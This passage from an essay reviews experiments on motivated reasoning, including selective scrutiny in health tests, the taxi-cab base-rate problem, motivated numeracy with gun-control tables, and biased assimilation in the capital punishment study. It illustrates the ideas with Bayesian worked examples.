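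Kunda interpreted Omoto and Borgida's dating study in the same way. White men who knew little more than a White woman's tastes did not like her more when they expected to date her. In studies where expecting to meet someone did increase liking, participants had read personality descriptions, or had read or watched the other person's account of themselves. Lack of interest probably does not explain the difference, since the men who expected a date seem to have paid more attention to the information they had. In the same study, White men who expected to date a Black woman rated her less favorably than men who expected a brief meeting with her. Kunda thought this might reflect how willing the men were to express prejudice in each situation, so the comparison is weak evidence about motivated reasoning.

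Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment makes her reading less secure. Irrelevant details such as a student's cheerfulness changed their participants' predictions of his grades, so a man who hoped for a pleasant evening might have treated a woman's favorite food as evidence that she was likable. One possible reply is that those participants had no wish about the student's grades, and the details only pulled their predictions toward the average. To infer from her favorite food that a woman is likable, a man has to move his judgment toward the conclusion he wants. To settle this, an experimenter would have to describe the same woman to different men in varying detail and see whether the bias appears as the detail increases.

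If Kunda is right, people can more easily reason toward the answer they want when they lack direct evidence than when they have nothing to argue from at all. Suppose a stranger on a train tells the runner only his favorite color. However much she might like his knee to survive a marathon, she has no basis for arguing that it would. Without a scan, she has little direct evidence about her own injury either, but she has months of training to remember, a theory about shoes, a clubmate's lost season and whatever she has read about running, and she could use these to argue for either answer. This ambiguity makes it easier for her to reach the answer she wants, much as people find it easier to think well of themselves on traits they can define to suit themselves.

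The probability that AI will cause human extinction is like the runner's knee in this respect, so the null result in the dating study is no reason to expect that people's estimates of it will be unaffected by their wishes.

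## Health-test experiments and the scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

People also encounter evidence they did not look for. Suppose the runner reads a magazine article reporting that knee pain just before a marathon usually means an injury. She can't overlook it as she might overlook a memory, but she can ask how many runners the researchers followed and whether any were like her. If she would not have asked these questions about a reassuring article, she is engaging in selective scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence.

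Even when people reject unwelcome evidence, it is hard to show that they do so because they want it to be false. In 1965, for example, Kassarjian and Cohen found that smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. But the smokers may have thought smoking was fairly safe before they heard of the report.

### Caffeine and the readers at risk

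Kunda tried to get around this problem in 1987 by giving men and women an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but consumption made no such difference among men. Men presumably have much the same beliefs about caffeine as women, so if heavy consumers doubted the article only because they already thought caffeine harmless, the men among them should have doubted it too. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious.

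The women may have been protecting more than their peace of mind about their health. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that bad news about coffee can also threaten a person's enjoyment of it or her sense of herself as a coffee drinker. The seriousness of the risk shouldn't change a woman's attachment to coffee, which suggests that health mattered. But a serious risk also gives her more reason to stop drinking it.

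The 1987 study did not show how the women arrived at their doubts. In 1989 Sherman and Kunda had people read one of two versions of a detailed description of a study, in which caffeine either promoted a serious disease or slowed it down. The first version threatened heavy consumers and the second threatened light consumers, so the threatened group included both. Threatened readers were less persuaded. They listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods lower on matters such as sample size, the trustworthiness of self-reports, and the prestige of the research institution.

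But threatened readers could still tell the study's strong features from its weak ones. They rated the strong features as strong, though less so than other readers did. Kunda attributed this to the plausibility constraint. A reader who knows that a large sample is better than a small one can't easily persuade herself of the opposite, but she can decide that this sample was only fairly large.

Kunda used the same idea to reinterpret research that seemed to contradict hers. In experiments by Petty, Cacioppo and others, students read arguments for policies they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them remembered more of the arguments than other students did. They were less persuaded by weak arguments, as their dislike of the policy would predict, but more persuaded by strong ones. Some researchers concluded that having a personal stake makes people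 more objective. Kunda objected that these studies rarely included anyone who would have welcomed the policy. Such people might have found the strong arguments even more persuasive, which would mean that the students read carefully but were still biased.

Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto came closer to testing this in 1986, using arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. People who cared more about the issue thought more about the arguments on both sides, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments was unfavorable. They also held more extreme opinions to begin with, so their stake in the issue may not explain the difference.

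### The strip that never changed color

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave participants what looked like evidence about their own bodies, whereas the caffeine readers had judged research on other people. The researchers said they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and asked each participant to put a drop of saliva on a test strip and watch whether it turned green. Some participants believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. According to a newspaper account reposted on the website Anecdote, the strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. Participants who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

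Everyone watched the same kind of paper strip, which might still have turned green at any moment. That possibility should have mattered as much to people with a good result as to people with a bad one, and someone who wanted to be sure she was healthy had every reason to keep watching. Instead, people tended to stop once they had the result they wanted, much as Kruglanski's theory of freezing would predict.

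The pattern also appears outside health. Decision Science News quotes a description of another experiment by Ditto and Lopez, in which participants learned about a student by turning over cards. Participants who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say.

Waiting and retesting show that people checked more, but not how well they checked. Ditto and colleagues examined this in 1998 by varying how reliable the enzyme test seemed. Renner, in *Biased Reasoning*, reports that participants with a good result accepted it about equally whether or not the test seemed reliable. Participants with a bad result doubted the test when it seemed unreliable, but when it seemed reliable, they accepted the result about as readily as others accepted good news.

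On this evidence, the people who received bad news reasoned better, because they took the quality of the test into account. Ditto and his colleagues concluded that people think hard about bad news and only a little about good news. This difference produces a bias even when no one is trying to argue the bad news away, because people miss flaws in welcome evidence that they would notice if it were unwelcome.

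This account and Kunda's lead to different predictions about strong evidence. If people only think more about unwelcome evidence, they should accept it fully when they find nothing wrong with it. If, as Kunda argues, they also choose beliefs and inferential rules that favor the conclusion they want, they should discount even good evidence slightly. The enzyme experiment fits the first prediction, and Sherman and Kunda's caffeine experiment fits the second. The results may differ because a research report has many features open to judgment, each of which a reader can discount slightly, while a plain statement that a test is reliable has fewer.

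### "Can I believe it?" and "Must I believe it?"

In 1991 Thomas Gilovich described selective scrutiny as a difference in the question people ask about a claim. People who want the claim to be true ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?" and can nearly always answer yes, because nearly every claim has something in its favor. People who want it to be false ask, "Must I believe this?" and can usually answer no, because nearly every piece of evidence has some flaw.

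Neither standard is unreasonable in itself. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), point out that American law uses a strict standard of proof in criminal trials and a looser one in civil trials, which is how O. J. Simpson could win his criminal case and lose the civil one. Unlike a court, which knows which standard applies before it hears the evidence, a motivated reasoner picks the standard according to the conclusion.

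Dawson and colleagues tested the idea with a logic puzzle. In its original form, the puzzle has four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. People often choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back, and forget the 7. Typically, only about 20 percent solve it.

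If an unwelcome claim makes people look for exceptions, they should do better at testing a rule when they want it to be false. In the first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they counted as high or low in "emotional lability." They then read about a supposed study of monks and rabbis. Some students had to test the hypothesis that everyone with high lability had died early, and others tested the same hypothesis about low lability. Each of four cards represented a person from the study, and the cards were labeled high lability, low lability, early death and late death. Students had to choose two cards to test the hypothesis.

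Among the students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46 percent (11 of 24) chose correctly, compared with 10 percent (2 of 20) of the rest. Almost everyone picked the card for the type named in the hypothesis. The threatened students did better because more of them also picked the card for the person who had died late, who could be an exception.

The second experiment used stereotypes that the 80 participants had suggested themselves, such as "All women are bad drivers," and let them turn over as many cards as they liked. When the stereotype was negative and about their own group, 52 percent solved the puzzle, compared with 16 percent of everyone else. If this were because people know more about their own group and so find exceptions more easily, they should also have done well with flattering stereotypes about it, but only 14 percent did. That comparison is weak because it rests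 on 14 people. People also do somewhat better on this puzzle when they already suspect that the rule is false, and few women believe that all women drive badly. The first experiment is less open to this objection because the students had presumably never heard of a link between emotional lability and early death.

These results are difficult to explain by effort alone. Dawson and colleagues note that offering people money for the right answer makes them try harder at this puzzle but doesn't make them much more successful. The unwelcome conclusion must therefore have led the threatened students to a better method. They probably didn't learn any logic from it, though. Dawson and colleagues suspect that they were thinking "this can't be right" and would do no better on the version with letters and numbers.

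In other studies that Dawson and colleagues mention, people who were reluctant to accept a claim examined the evidence carefully and still accepted the claim if the evidence was solid.

In the card experiments, the wish seems to have increased doubt about unwelcome claims without reducing doubt about welcome ones, because students who tested a welcome or neutral rule did about as badly as people usually do. But with success rates that low, they could hardly have done much worse. Hagenbach and Saucet, in *Motivated Skepticism*, found the opposite pattern in a game where one player knows a fact and decides what to disclose to another. The second player ought to be suspicious about whatever the first leaves out. When the fact concerned the second players' self-image, they were less suspicious than usual if suspicion led to a conclusion they disliked, and no more suspicious than usual if it led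 to one they liked.

The last finding does not fit easily with Gilovich's account, which implies that people should become more skeptical whenever skepticism would help them. Doubting another player's motives is a very different task from looking for an exception to a rule. But people can reach biased conclusions either by adding doubts about unwelcome evidence or by dropping doubts about welcome evidence.

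### Ten findings, five on each side

Suppose the runner collects ten equally strong findings about her knee, five suggesting that it will hold up and five that it won't. A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a finding. It is the probability of seeing the finding if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A painless jog has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it is twice as probable with a sound knee as with an injured one.

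The runner begins at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. If the findings are independent, each encouraging one doubles the odds and each discouraging one halves them. Five doublings and five halvings cancel out, so if she counts every finding, she ends at 50 percent again.

Now suppose that two findings on each side really are worthless, perhaps because the sample was tiny or the runners were all beginners. She checks only the five discouraging findings, discovers the two bad ones and throws them out. She then has five doublings and three halvings:

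2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. If she had checked both sides equally, she would have thrown out two findings from each and stayed at 50 percent.

She has made no mistake about the findings she checked, and a physiotherapist who reviewed her reasons for rejecting those two would agree with both. Her error comes entirely from the encouraging findings she never examined, so she keeps her illusion of objectivity.

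Each discouraging finding she dismisses doubles the odds again. If she dismissed all five, the odds would reach 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. But she would need a plausible objection to each, and the experiments suggest that people have trouble rejecting evidence that looks sound.

With fewer findings, she has less to dismiss. If she has one on each side and throws out the discouraging one, the odds are 2 to 1 and her probability rises from 50 percent to 67 percent, which is as far as she can get this way. The limit depends on both the strength and the amount of the unwelcome evidence. Dismissing a single discouraging finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 would take her from 50 percent to 91 percent. But when observations are few and weak, selective scrutiny of the data can shift a probability only modestly. Someone who begins at 50 percent on such a question and ends at 95 percent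 must have got most of the way by other means, such as selective scrutiny of arguments and analogies.

### When closer checking is reasonable

It can be rational to check bad news more carefully, because bad news is often surprising and surprising results are more likely to be wrong. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that people's prior beliefs affect how closely they examine new information. This can happen even when people have no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

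Suppose 2,000 people take a test for an enzyme deficiency that 20 of them have, and the test is wrong 5 percent of the time. It correctly identifies 19 of the 20, but it also gives a bad result to 99 of the 1,980 healthy people. So 99 of the 118 bad results are false, compared with only 1 of the 1,882 good results. People with a bad result should therefore ask for another test, while those with a good result can reasonably accept it.

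The same arithmetic weakens the 1998 experiment as evidence of a motive. If the test is wrong 25 percent of the time instead, a good result is still correct more than 99 percent of the time, so people with good results lose little by ignoring the test's reliability. For people with bad results, the chance that the result is correct falls from about 16 percent to about 3 percent, so they have good reason to care about reliability. If the participants assumed that the deficiency was rare, this reasoning would roughly explain their behavior. It wouldn't explain all of it, because it should also have led them to doubt a bad result from the reliable test, which they mostly accepted.

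Renner separated the effect of bad news from that of surprising news by studying 590 people at a real cholesterol screening in Berlin. They wrote down what result they expected, had their cholesterol measured, and then rated how likely it was that the result was wrong or only a temporary fluctuation. Of the 413 who got a bad result, the 285 who had expected one did not discount it, but the 128 who had expected a good result did. Both groups got unwelcome news, so a simple tendency to reject such news does not explain why only one group doubted it.

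Six months later the same people took a second test. They discounted a bad result only if it contradicted the first one. They also doubted a good result if it was unexpected and contradicted the first, so they were able to question good news. But people who expected a good result accepted it even when their first result had been bad. That looks like wishful thinking, although some of them may have changed their diet since the first test and had reason to expect an improvement.

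Renner suggests that paying more attention to threatening or unexpected information is adaptive, since people have limited attention and such information may require them to act. This is a good reason to check bad news before acting on it, but a weaker reason to accept good news without checking it, because a person who wrongly believes she is healthy may miss a treatment she needs.

The defense also depends on the bad news being surprising, which it isn't in the example of the ten findings. The runner began at 50 percent, so she had no more reason to expect an encouraging finding than a discouraging one, and no reason to suspect errors on one side only. If she had begun at 90 percent because her knee had recovered many times before, she could justify looking harder at the discouraging findings, though she would still need to ask whether she had reached that 90 percent fairly.

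## The taxi-cab problem and the choice of inferential rules

If the runner starts from 90 percent, she is treating her past recoveries as evidence about the present ache. That means using a base rate, which is how often something happens in general, before considering evidence about the particular case. She could also ignore her history and go only by how the knee feels today. Kunda thought a wish could influence how people choose between inferential rules like these.

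### One accident, two answers

In 1972 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a problem whose answer can depend heavily on the inferential rule they use. In the standard wording, which *Judgment Heuristics and Biases* reproduces, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85 percent of cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he gets the color right 80 percent of the time. People are then asked how likely it is that the cab was Blue.

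Suppose the witness sees 100 of the city's cabs. Fifteen are Blue, and he correctly calls 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Green, and he mistakes 17 of those for Blue. He therefore says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times:

(0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 41%

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. According to Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019), most people gave a higher figure, above 50 percent, and some answers were above 80. Anyone who ignores the base rate and relies on the witness alone will say 80 percent, which amounts to assuming that the two companies have the same number of cabs.

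The choice of rule nearly doubles the estimate, from 41 to 80 percent, although nobody disputes the number of cabs or the reliability of the witness. The odds rise from 12:17 to 4:1, a factor of about 5.7. The runner gained only a factor of 4 by throwing out two discouraging findings, and she needed a plausible objection to each. To reach the higher estimate here, a person only has to overlook the sizes of the two fleets.

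### The lawyer's answer

In 1987, Ginossar and Trope used the cab problem to test whether a goal affects the use of base rates. In the version Kunda describes, the witness said the car was green. People usually ignore the base rate in this problem. But people asked to answer as if they were the green car company's lawyer used the base rate, and their estimates of the probability that the car was green were considerably lower when green cars were rare.

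The participants who played lawyers presumably wanted to conclude that the car was not green, and a low base rate helped them do so. But a lawyer's job is to make the best case for a client, so they may have given the answer they thought a lawyer would give, without believing it. The experiment is better evidence that people can find the base rate when they need an argument than that wanting a conclusion changes what they believe.

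In the second study Kunda cites, by Sanitioso and herself, the participants had a personal reason to prefer one conclusion. They had to decide how many athletic competitions to observe before predicting how the athletes would rank at the end of the season. Some expected each observation to take a lot of effort, and others expected little. They also judged how well a single competition and several combined would predict the final scores. Only those who expected a lot of effort thought that several competitions would be a better guide than one.

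This seems surprising, since people who want to avoid work might be expected to deny that more data helps. Kunda's explanation is that believing in the value of larger samples can justify collecting a fairly small one, because if predictions improve quickly with each competition, a few are enough. Suppose a participant wants to be 80 percent accurate and thinks one competition would make her 50 percent accurate. If each further competition adds 10 points, she needs four in all, but if each adds only 2 points, she needs sixteen.

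The argument is ingenious, but a participant could also have justified a small sample by deciding that one competition was nearly as good a guide as ten. The participants who faced hard work did not do this, perhaps because it seemed less reasonable to them, but the possibility makes it harder to say which rule their goal should have favored.

### Biased search or harder thinking?

Kunda thought random assignment protected both experiments from the objection about prior beliefs, but she raised another objection herself, that the goal may only have made people think harder. In both experiments, the convenient rule was also the better one, so thinking harder could have led people to it. Someone who thinks harder about the cab problem is more likely to notice the base rate, and someone facing a tedious task may think more carefully about how much data it requires.

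Kunda described two designs that would settle the matter. The first gives people the same goal but varies whether a rule helps or hurts them. Suppose every participant plays the lawyer for the green company, but half learn that 15 percent of cars are green and half learn that 85 percent are. For the second half, Bayes' rule gives a 96 percent probability that the car was green, so ignoring the base rate and accepting the witness's 80 percent would help the client. Lawyers who think harder should use the base rate in both cases. Lawyers who search for a convenient rule should use it only when green cars are rare. Ginossar and Trope varied the base rate, but Kunda could not tell from their design and results whether all the lawyers had used it or only those it helped.

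The second design tests whether people with opposite goals use different but equally complex rules. If they do, the difference can't come from one group thinking harder than the other.

### Tables with reversible labels

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment much like Kunda's first design. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it implied. For some the study was about a skin cream, and for others it was about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The following numbers come from an example in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*:

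| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

People tend to use one of two shortcuts. They compare the 223 cities with gun control where crime rose with either the 75 where it fell or the 107 cities without gun control where it rose. Either way, gun control seems to increase crime. The valid rule is to compare proportions. Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control and 84 percent of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. If the experimenters swap the two column headings, the shortcuts favor gun control and the valid rule counts against it. A supporter of gun control wants the same conclusion in both versions, but the valid rule supports it only in the first.

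Kahan and colleagues found that people more often got the right answer when it suited their politics. Using a statistical model, they estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy (skill and ease with numbers) and 45 points among those with high numeracy. They concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working out the proportions only when the shortcut gives an answer they dislike. This would fit Kunda's theory, since people who know more rules have more to choose from.

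The first part of the result has held up better than the second. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five topics, including health care and immigration. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, or 8.1 points after controlling for their prior beliefs about the topic. But numeracy helped people equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and also found no greater polarization among numerate people.

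Harder thinking in general can't explain the political bias, because it would help people equally with welcome and unwelcome answers. People might still think harder only when their first answer is unwelcome, as Ditto and his colleagues proposed for medical tests. McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, tested this in three studies with 2,799 participants. The bias was unrelated to how much effort people put in or whether they had found a valid rule, so people reached the right answer more often when they liked it, but for the wrong reasons. With the table above, for example, a supporter of gun control might point out that crime fell in 75 cities with gun control and only 21 without it. Her conclusion is correct, but her reason ignores how many cities are in each group.

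These people's rationales, right or wrong, had some influence on how they judged further cases, so they were not just stating their politics. The tables therefore do support a bias in the choice of rules, though a cruder one than Kahan and colleagues described. People seem to accept whatever rationale leads to the answer they want, and the plausibility constraint has little effect if they can't tell a good rationale from a bad one.

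Seeing the rules side by side may make the constraint stricter. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) asked some of their 76 students to choose the best interpretation of the data from a list before answering. Among the more numerate students, the gap between welcome and unwelcome problems was 25 points without the list and 3 points with it, and those who saw the list gave more right answers overall. This suggests that wanting a particular conclusion had kept the valid rule from coming to mind, but that they could recognize the rule when they saw it. Among the less numerate, the gap fell from 26 points to 11, but they also gave fewer right answers, so the list had hardly improved their judgment of the evidence. The study was small, and nearly a third of the numerate students who saw the list suspected they were being tested for bias.

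People also apply standards for sample size selectively. In five experiments described in *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026), 7,040 participants read research abstracts that were identical except for how morally desirable their conclusions were. Those who found a conclusion offensive were more likely to endorse a set of contradictory complaints, including that the samples were too small. They may also have found the offensive conclusions less believable, but that wouldn't justify contradictory complaints.

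### Which cases to count

Only one rule is valid for the tables, so a researcher can tell who used a wrong one, but many real questions have several respectable rules. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank point out that competing schools of statistics have long given different answers to the same real-world problems. Even people who agree to use a base rate have to choose a reference class, the group of cases from which they take it.

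In the cab problem, the reference class is all the cabs in the city. But suppose that Blue has 40 percent of the cabs on the road at the hour of the accident, because Green's drivers mostly work days, and only 5 percent of the cabs in the district where it happened. All three figures can be true at once. With the same witness, Bayes' rule gives very different answers:

| Reference class | Share of Blue cabs | Probability that the cab was Blue |
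|---|---|---|
| Cabs in that district | 5% | 17% |
| All cabs in the city | 15% | 41% |
| Cabs on the road at that hour | 40% | 73% |

Blue's lawyer would prefer the rule based on the district, and Green's lawyer the rule based on the hour. The rules are equally complex, so comparing the two lawyers would meet the requirements of Kunda's second design. Each lawyer could give a sensible reason for the choice, since the place and time of an accident both affect which cabs are nearby. Neither calculation would contain an arithmetic mistake.

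The obvious compromise is to count only the cabs in that district at that hour, but there may be only six, or nobody may have counted them. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but usually contains fewer observations, so "use the most similar cases" and "use the largest sample" are both good advice but often conflict. The runner can count her own earlier aches, which are few but involve the same knee, or look up hundreds of strangers who had knee pain before a race. If her own aches all went away and many of the strangers dropped out, her wish can determine which group she relies on without her rejecting any fact.

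*It depends*, by Van Boven, Ramos and colleagues, explains how a similar choice comes up in politics. Even if most terrorists among a country's immigrants are Muslim, hardly any Muslim immigrants are terrorists, because terrorism is so rare. A person who wants to restrict Muslim immigration can cite the proportion of immigrant terrorists who are Muslim, while an opponent can cite the proportion of Muslim immigrants who are terrorists. The second proportion is the one that bears on how dangerous a Muslim immigrant is likely to be.

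People also rarely notice that they are switching rules, because they do it all the time even when they don't want a particular conclusion. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) report in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see clearly how a sample arose or what part chance played. Someone who uses a base rate for a lottery but ignores one for a job interview does not feel inconsistent, so she is unlikely to notice if what she wants to believe also affects when she uses one.

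For common events, people can check how well a reference class has predicted past cases. The city could find out whether the hour or the district better predicted which company's cabs were in earlier accidents, and one of the lawyers would then have a harder case to make. For an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to check, so people can keep defending whichever class gives the answer they prefer.

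## The capital punishment study and the problem of prior beliefs

When people disagree about which cases to count, better studies can settle the question only if both sides can recognize a good study. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested this by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one favorable to each side. Both groups thought the study they agreed with was better, and both said they now held their original view more strongly.

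Hutmacher and colleagues cite this experiment as one of the earliest demonstrations of selective evaluation, which they consider the clearest form of motivated reasoning. But Lord and colleagues' subtitle refers to the effects of "prior theories," which are beliefs rather than wishes.

### One study on each side

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent opinions. Half favored the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, and half opposed it and believed it did not. The researchers invented two studies of deterrence. One followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighboring states with and without the death penalty. Some students read that the first study had found deterrence and the second had not. Others read the reverse, so a difference in quality between the methods could not explain why the groups disagreed.

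The students first saw only a study's result, and rated how far it had changed their minds on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read how the researchers had done the study, what critics had said about it and how the researchers had replied. For example, critics might complain that a different ten pairs of states could have given the opposite result, and the researchers might reply that they had tried another ten pairs and found much the same. The students then rated the study and again reported how far their minds had changed. Finally, they repeated these steps with the other study.

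These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study, on the same scale:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Before reading the details, both groups moved toward whichever result they saw. Supporters said their belief in deterrence rose by 1.9 points after the favorable result and fell by 0.9 after the unfavorable one. Opponents reported a rise of 0.7 and a fall of 1.6. After reading the details, supporters reported a rise of 0.7 points for each study, including the one that found no deterrence. Opponents reported falls of 1.0 and 0.8.

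This pattern fits the plausibility constraint. A student who sees only the studies' results has little material for an argument. Once she has read the methods, criticisms and replies, she can cite the critics against the study that contradicts her view and the researchers' replies in defense of the other. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, examined the process more closely in two experiments. People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their prior beliefs, tried harder to refute those arguments and judged them weaker.

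### Did the two sides really move apart?

In 2014, researchers repeated the experiment online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents and found much the same bias in the ratings. Supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents rated it 2.8 points higher. But when people read only a result they disliked, it changed their beliefs less than in the original experiment. The result against deterrence lowered supporters' belief in it by only 0.3 points, and the result in favor raised opponents' belief by only 0.2. People may therefore be able to resist an unwelcome result without being given a reason to, perhaps because they think of their own reasons.

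Both groups again reported that their opinions had become stronger. However, asking people how much they have changed is a poor way to measure change, since someone with strong feelings may use the question to restate a position. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in the changes they reported on capital punishment. But researchers who repeated the 1979 experiment and measured attitudes before and after the evidence have not found that the two sides moved apart.

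Some people do polarize. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who move from neutral to moderate. Only the first change is really polarization, and it was uncommon after mixed evidence.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group, because every student read both studies. In 2014, researchers randomly assigned participants to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. The views of both supporters and opponents of capital punishment shifted in the direction of the evidence they received.

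Perhaps many participants in such experiments don't care enough about the issue to defend their views. *The Fairest Test* describes a study, conducted with Patrick Liu, that addressed this by asking people which political issues mattered to them and having a language model write counterarguments for each person. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of deeply held views, while vitriolic ones made their attitudes more extreme. This suggests that a hostile attack is more likely than contrary evidence to drive people further apart.

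### Two readers without a wish

The bias in the ratings has held up much better than the polarization, but it could arise even in people who don't want a particular answer to be true. Suppose Nadia thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Paul thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Neither cares which answer is true. Both assume that half of all studies on the subject are sound and find the truth, while the other half are flawed and equally likely to reach either answer.

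Nadia reads a study that finds deterrence. Given what she believes, a sound study had an 80 percent chance of finding it and a flawed one had a 50 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this study is sound is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 62%

If the study had found no deterrence, the probability would have been:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 29%

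Paul's figures are the reverse of Nadia's, so the two disagree about the studies much as the students did. Each distrusts the study that conflicts with their prior beliefs, just as anyone would distrust a thermometer that showed 90 degrees in a snowstorm.

The example doesn't produce polarization, though. If deterrence is real, a study has a 75 percent chance of finding deterrence, because all the sound studies and half the flawed ones will. If deterrence is not real, the chance is 25 percent. The first study therefore triples Nadia's odds, from 4:1 to 12:1. A study with the opposite result divides them by three, so she returns to 80 percent. Paul returns to 20 percent by the same calculation.

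Now suppose Nadia decides that the study against deterrence is probably flawed, throws it out and counts the other in full. She ends at 12 to 1, or 92 percent. This is a mistake because she has used her prior belief twice, first as her starting point and then to decide which evidence to count. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out that not every bias in reading research violates a norm of good reasoning. In this example, Nadia can reasonably trust one study more than the other, but she can't reasonably throw one out.

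Readers of the same evidence can even end up disagreeing more without making a mistake, if they also disagree about something else, such as which way researchers are biased. Suppose Nadia thinks that most criminologists dislike the death penalty and tend to produce results against it. She will then learn little from a study against it and a lot from a study in favor. If Paul believes that criminologists lean the other way, the same two studies will move his view in the opposite direction.

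This defense of Nadia assumes that she reached her 80 percent by weighing evidence fairly. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one view that people's outlooks usually rest on experience and argument, so people can rationally expect more flaws in evidence that contradicts those outlooks. A rival view holds that people should judge a study's quality regardless of whether they like its result, especially since they have often chosen which sources to trust. Experiments can show whether people follow Bayes' rule, but not whether they should.

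### Why random assignment may not be enough

The objection also applies to much of the later research on politics. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes the two standard designs in this research. In outcome-switching designs, people read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In party-cue designs, they read identical information endorsed by either their own side or the other side.

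Experimenters assign the versions at random, so they can be confident that any difference in people's judgments comes from the version. To conclude that a wish caused the difference, they must also assume that the version affects judgments only through that wish. Tappin and colleagues call this the excludability assumption and argue that these designs often violate it. Changing the conclusion changes how surprising it is as well as how welcome, and readers may trust one endorser more than another.

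Running more experiments of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Ditto, Liu and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Partisan Bias in Liberals and Conservatives*, combined 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. With that much data, it is hard to dismiss partisan bias as a fluke, but if the individual experiments don't separate the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs, averaging them won't either.

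Researchers can try to measure the effects of prior beliefs and wishes separately. When Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment with the gun-control tables, controlling for prior beliefs reduced the political bias only slightly. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which people reported whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, and only some of them knew its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. The ratings from people who did not know the results are especially useful because without them there is no unbiased rating to compare the others with.

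Even so, measuring beliefs and wishes separately may not be enough to separate their effects. A person's support for a policy may come from her belief that it works, or may have caused that belief. Suppose the runner's wish to race has already raised her starting probability that the knee is sound from 50 to 80 percent. She will then respond to each new finding in the same way as someone who reached 80 percent through honest experience.

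The political scientist Andrew Little has shown formally how similar the two cases can look. In a later paper, *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) say that a motive that affects only prior beliefs is nearly impossible to detect with any study design. They also consider it less of a problem in the long term, because people who start from different beliefs will converge as they get more information. That is less reassuring for a question such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, where little direct evidence accumulates.

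### Isolating the wish

One solution is to use information that ought not to affect a person's trust in its source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked participants for their beliefs about a political fact, then sent each one a message that the truth was above or below the median of that participant's own beliefs. Suppose a man thinks that a murder rate is equally likely to be above or below 6 per 100,000. A message tells him that it is above 6, but he doesn't know whether the source is truthful or false. He thinks either kind of source had a 50 percent chance of sending that message, so he has learned nothing about the source, whatever his prior belief was.

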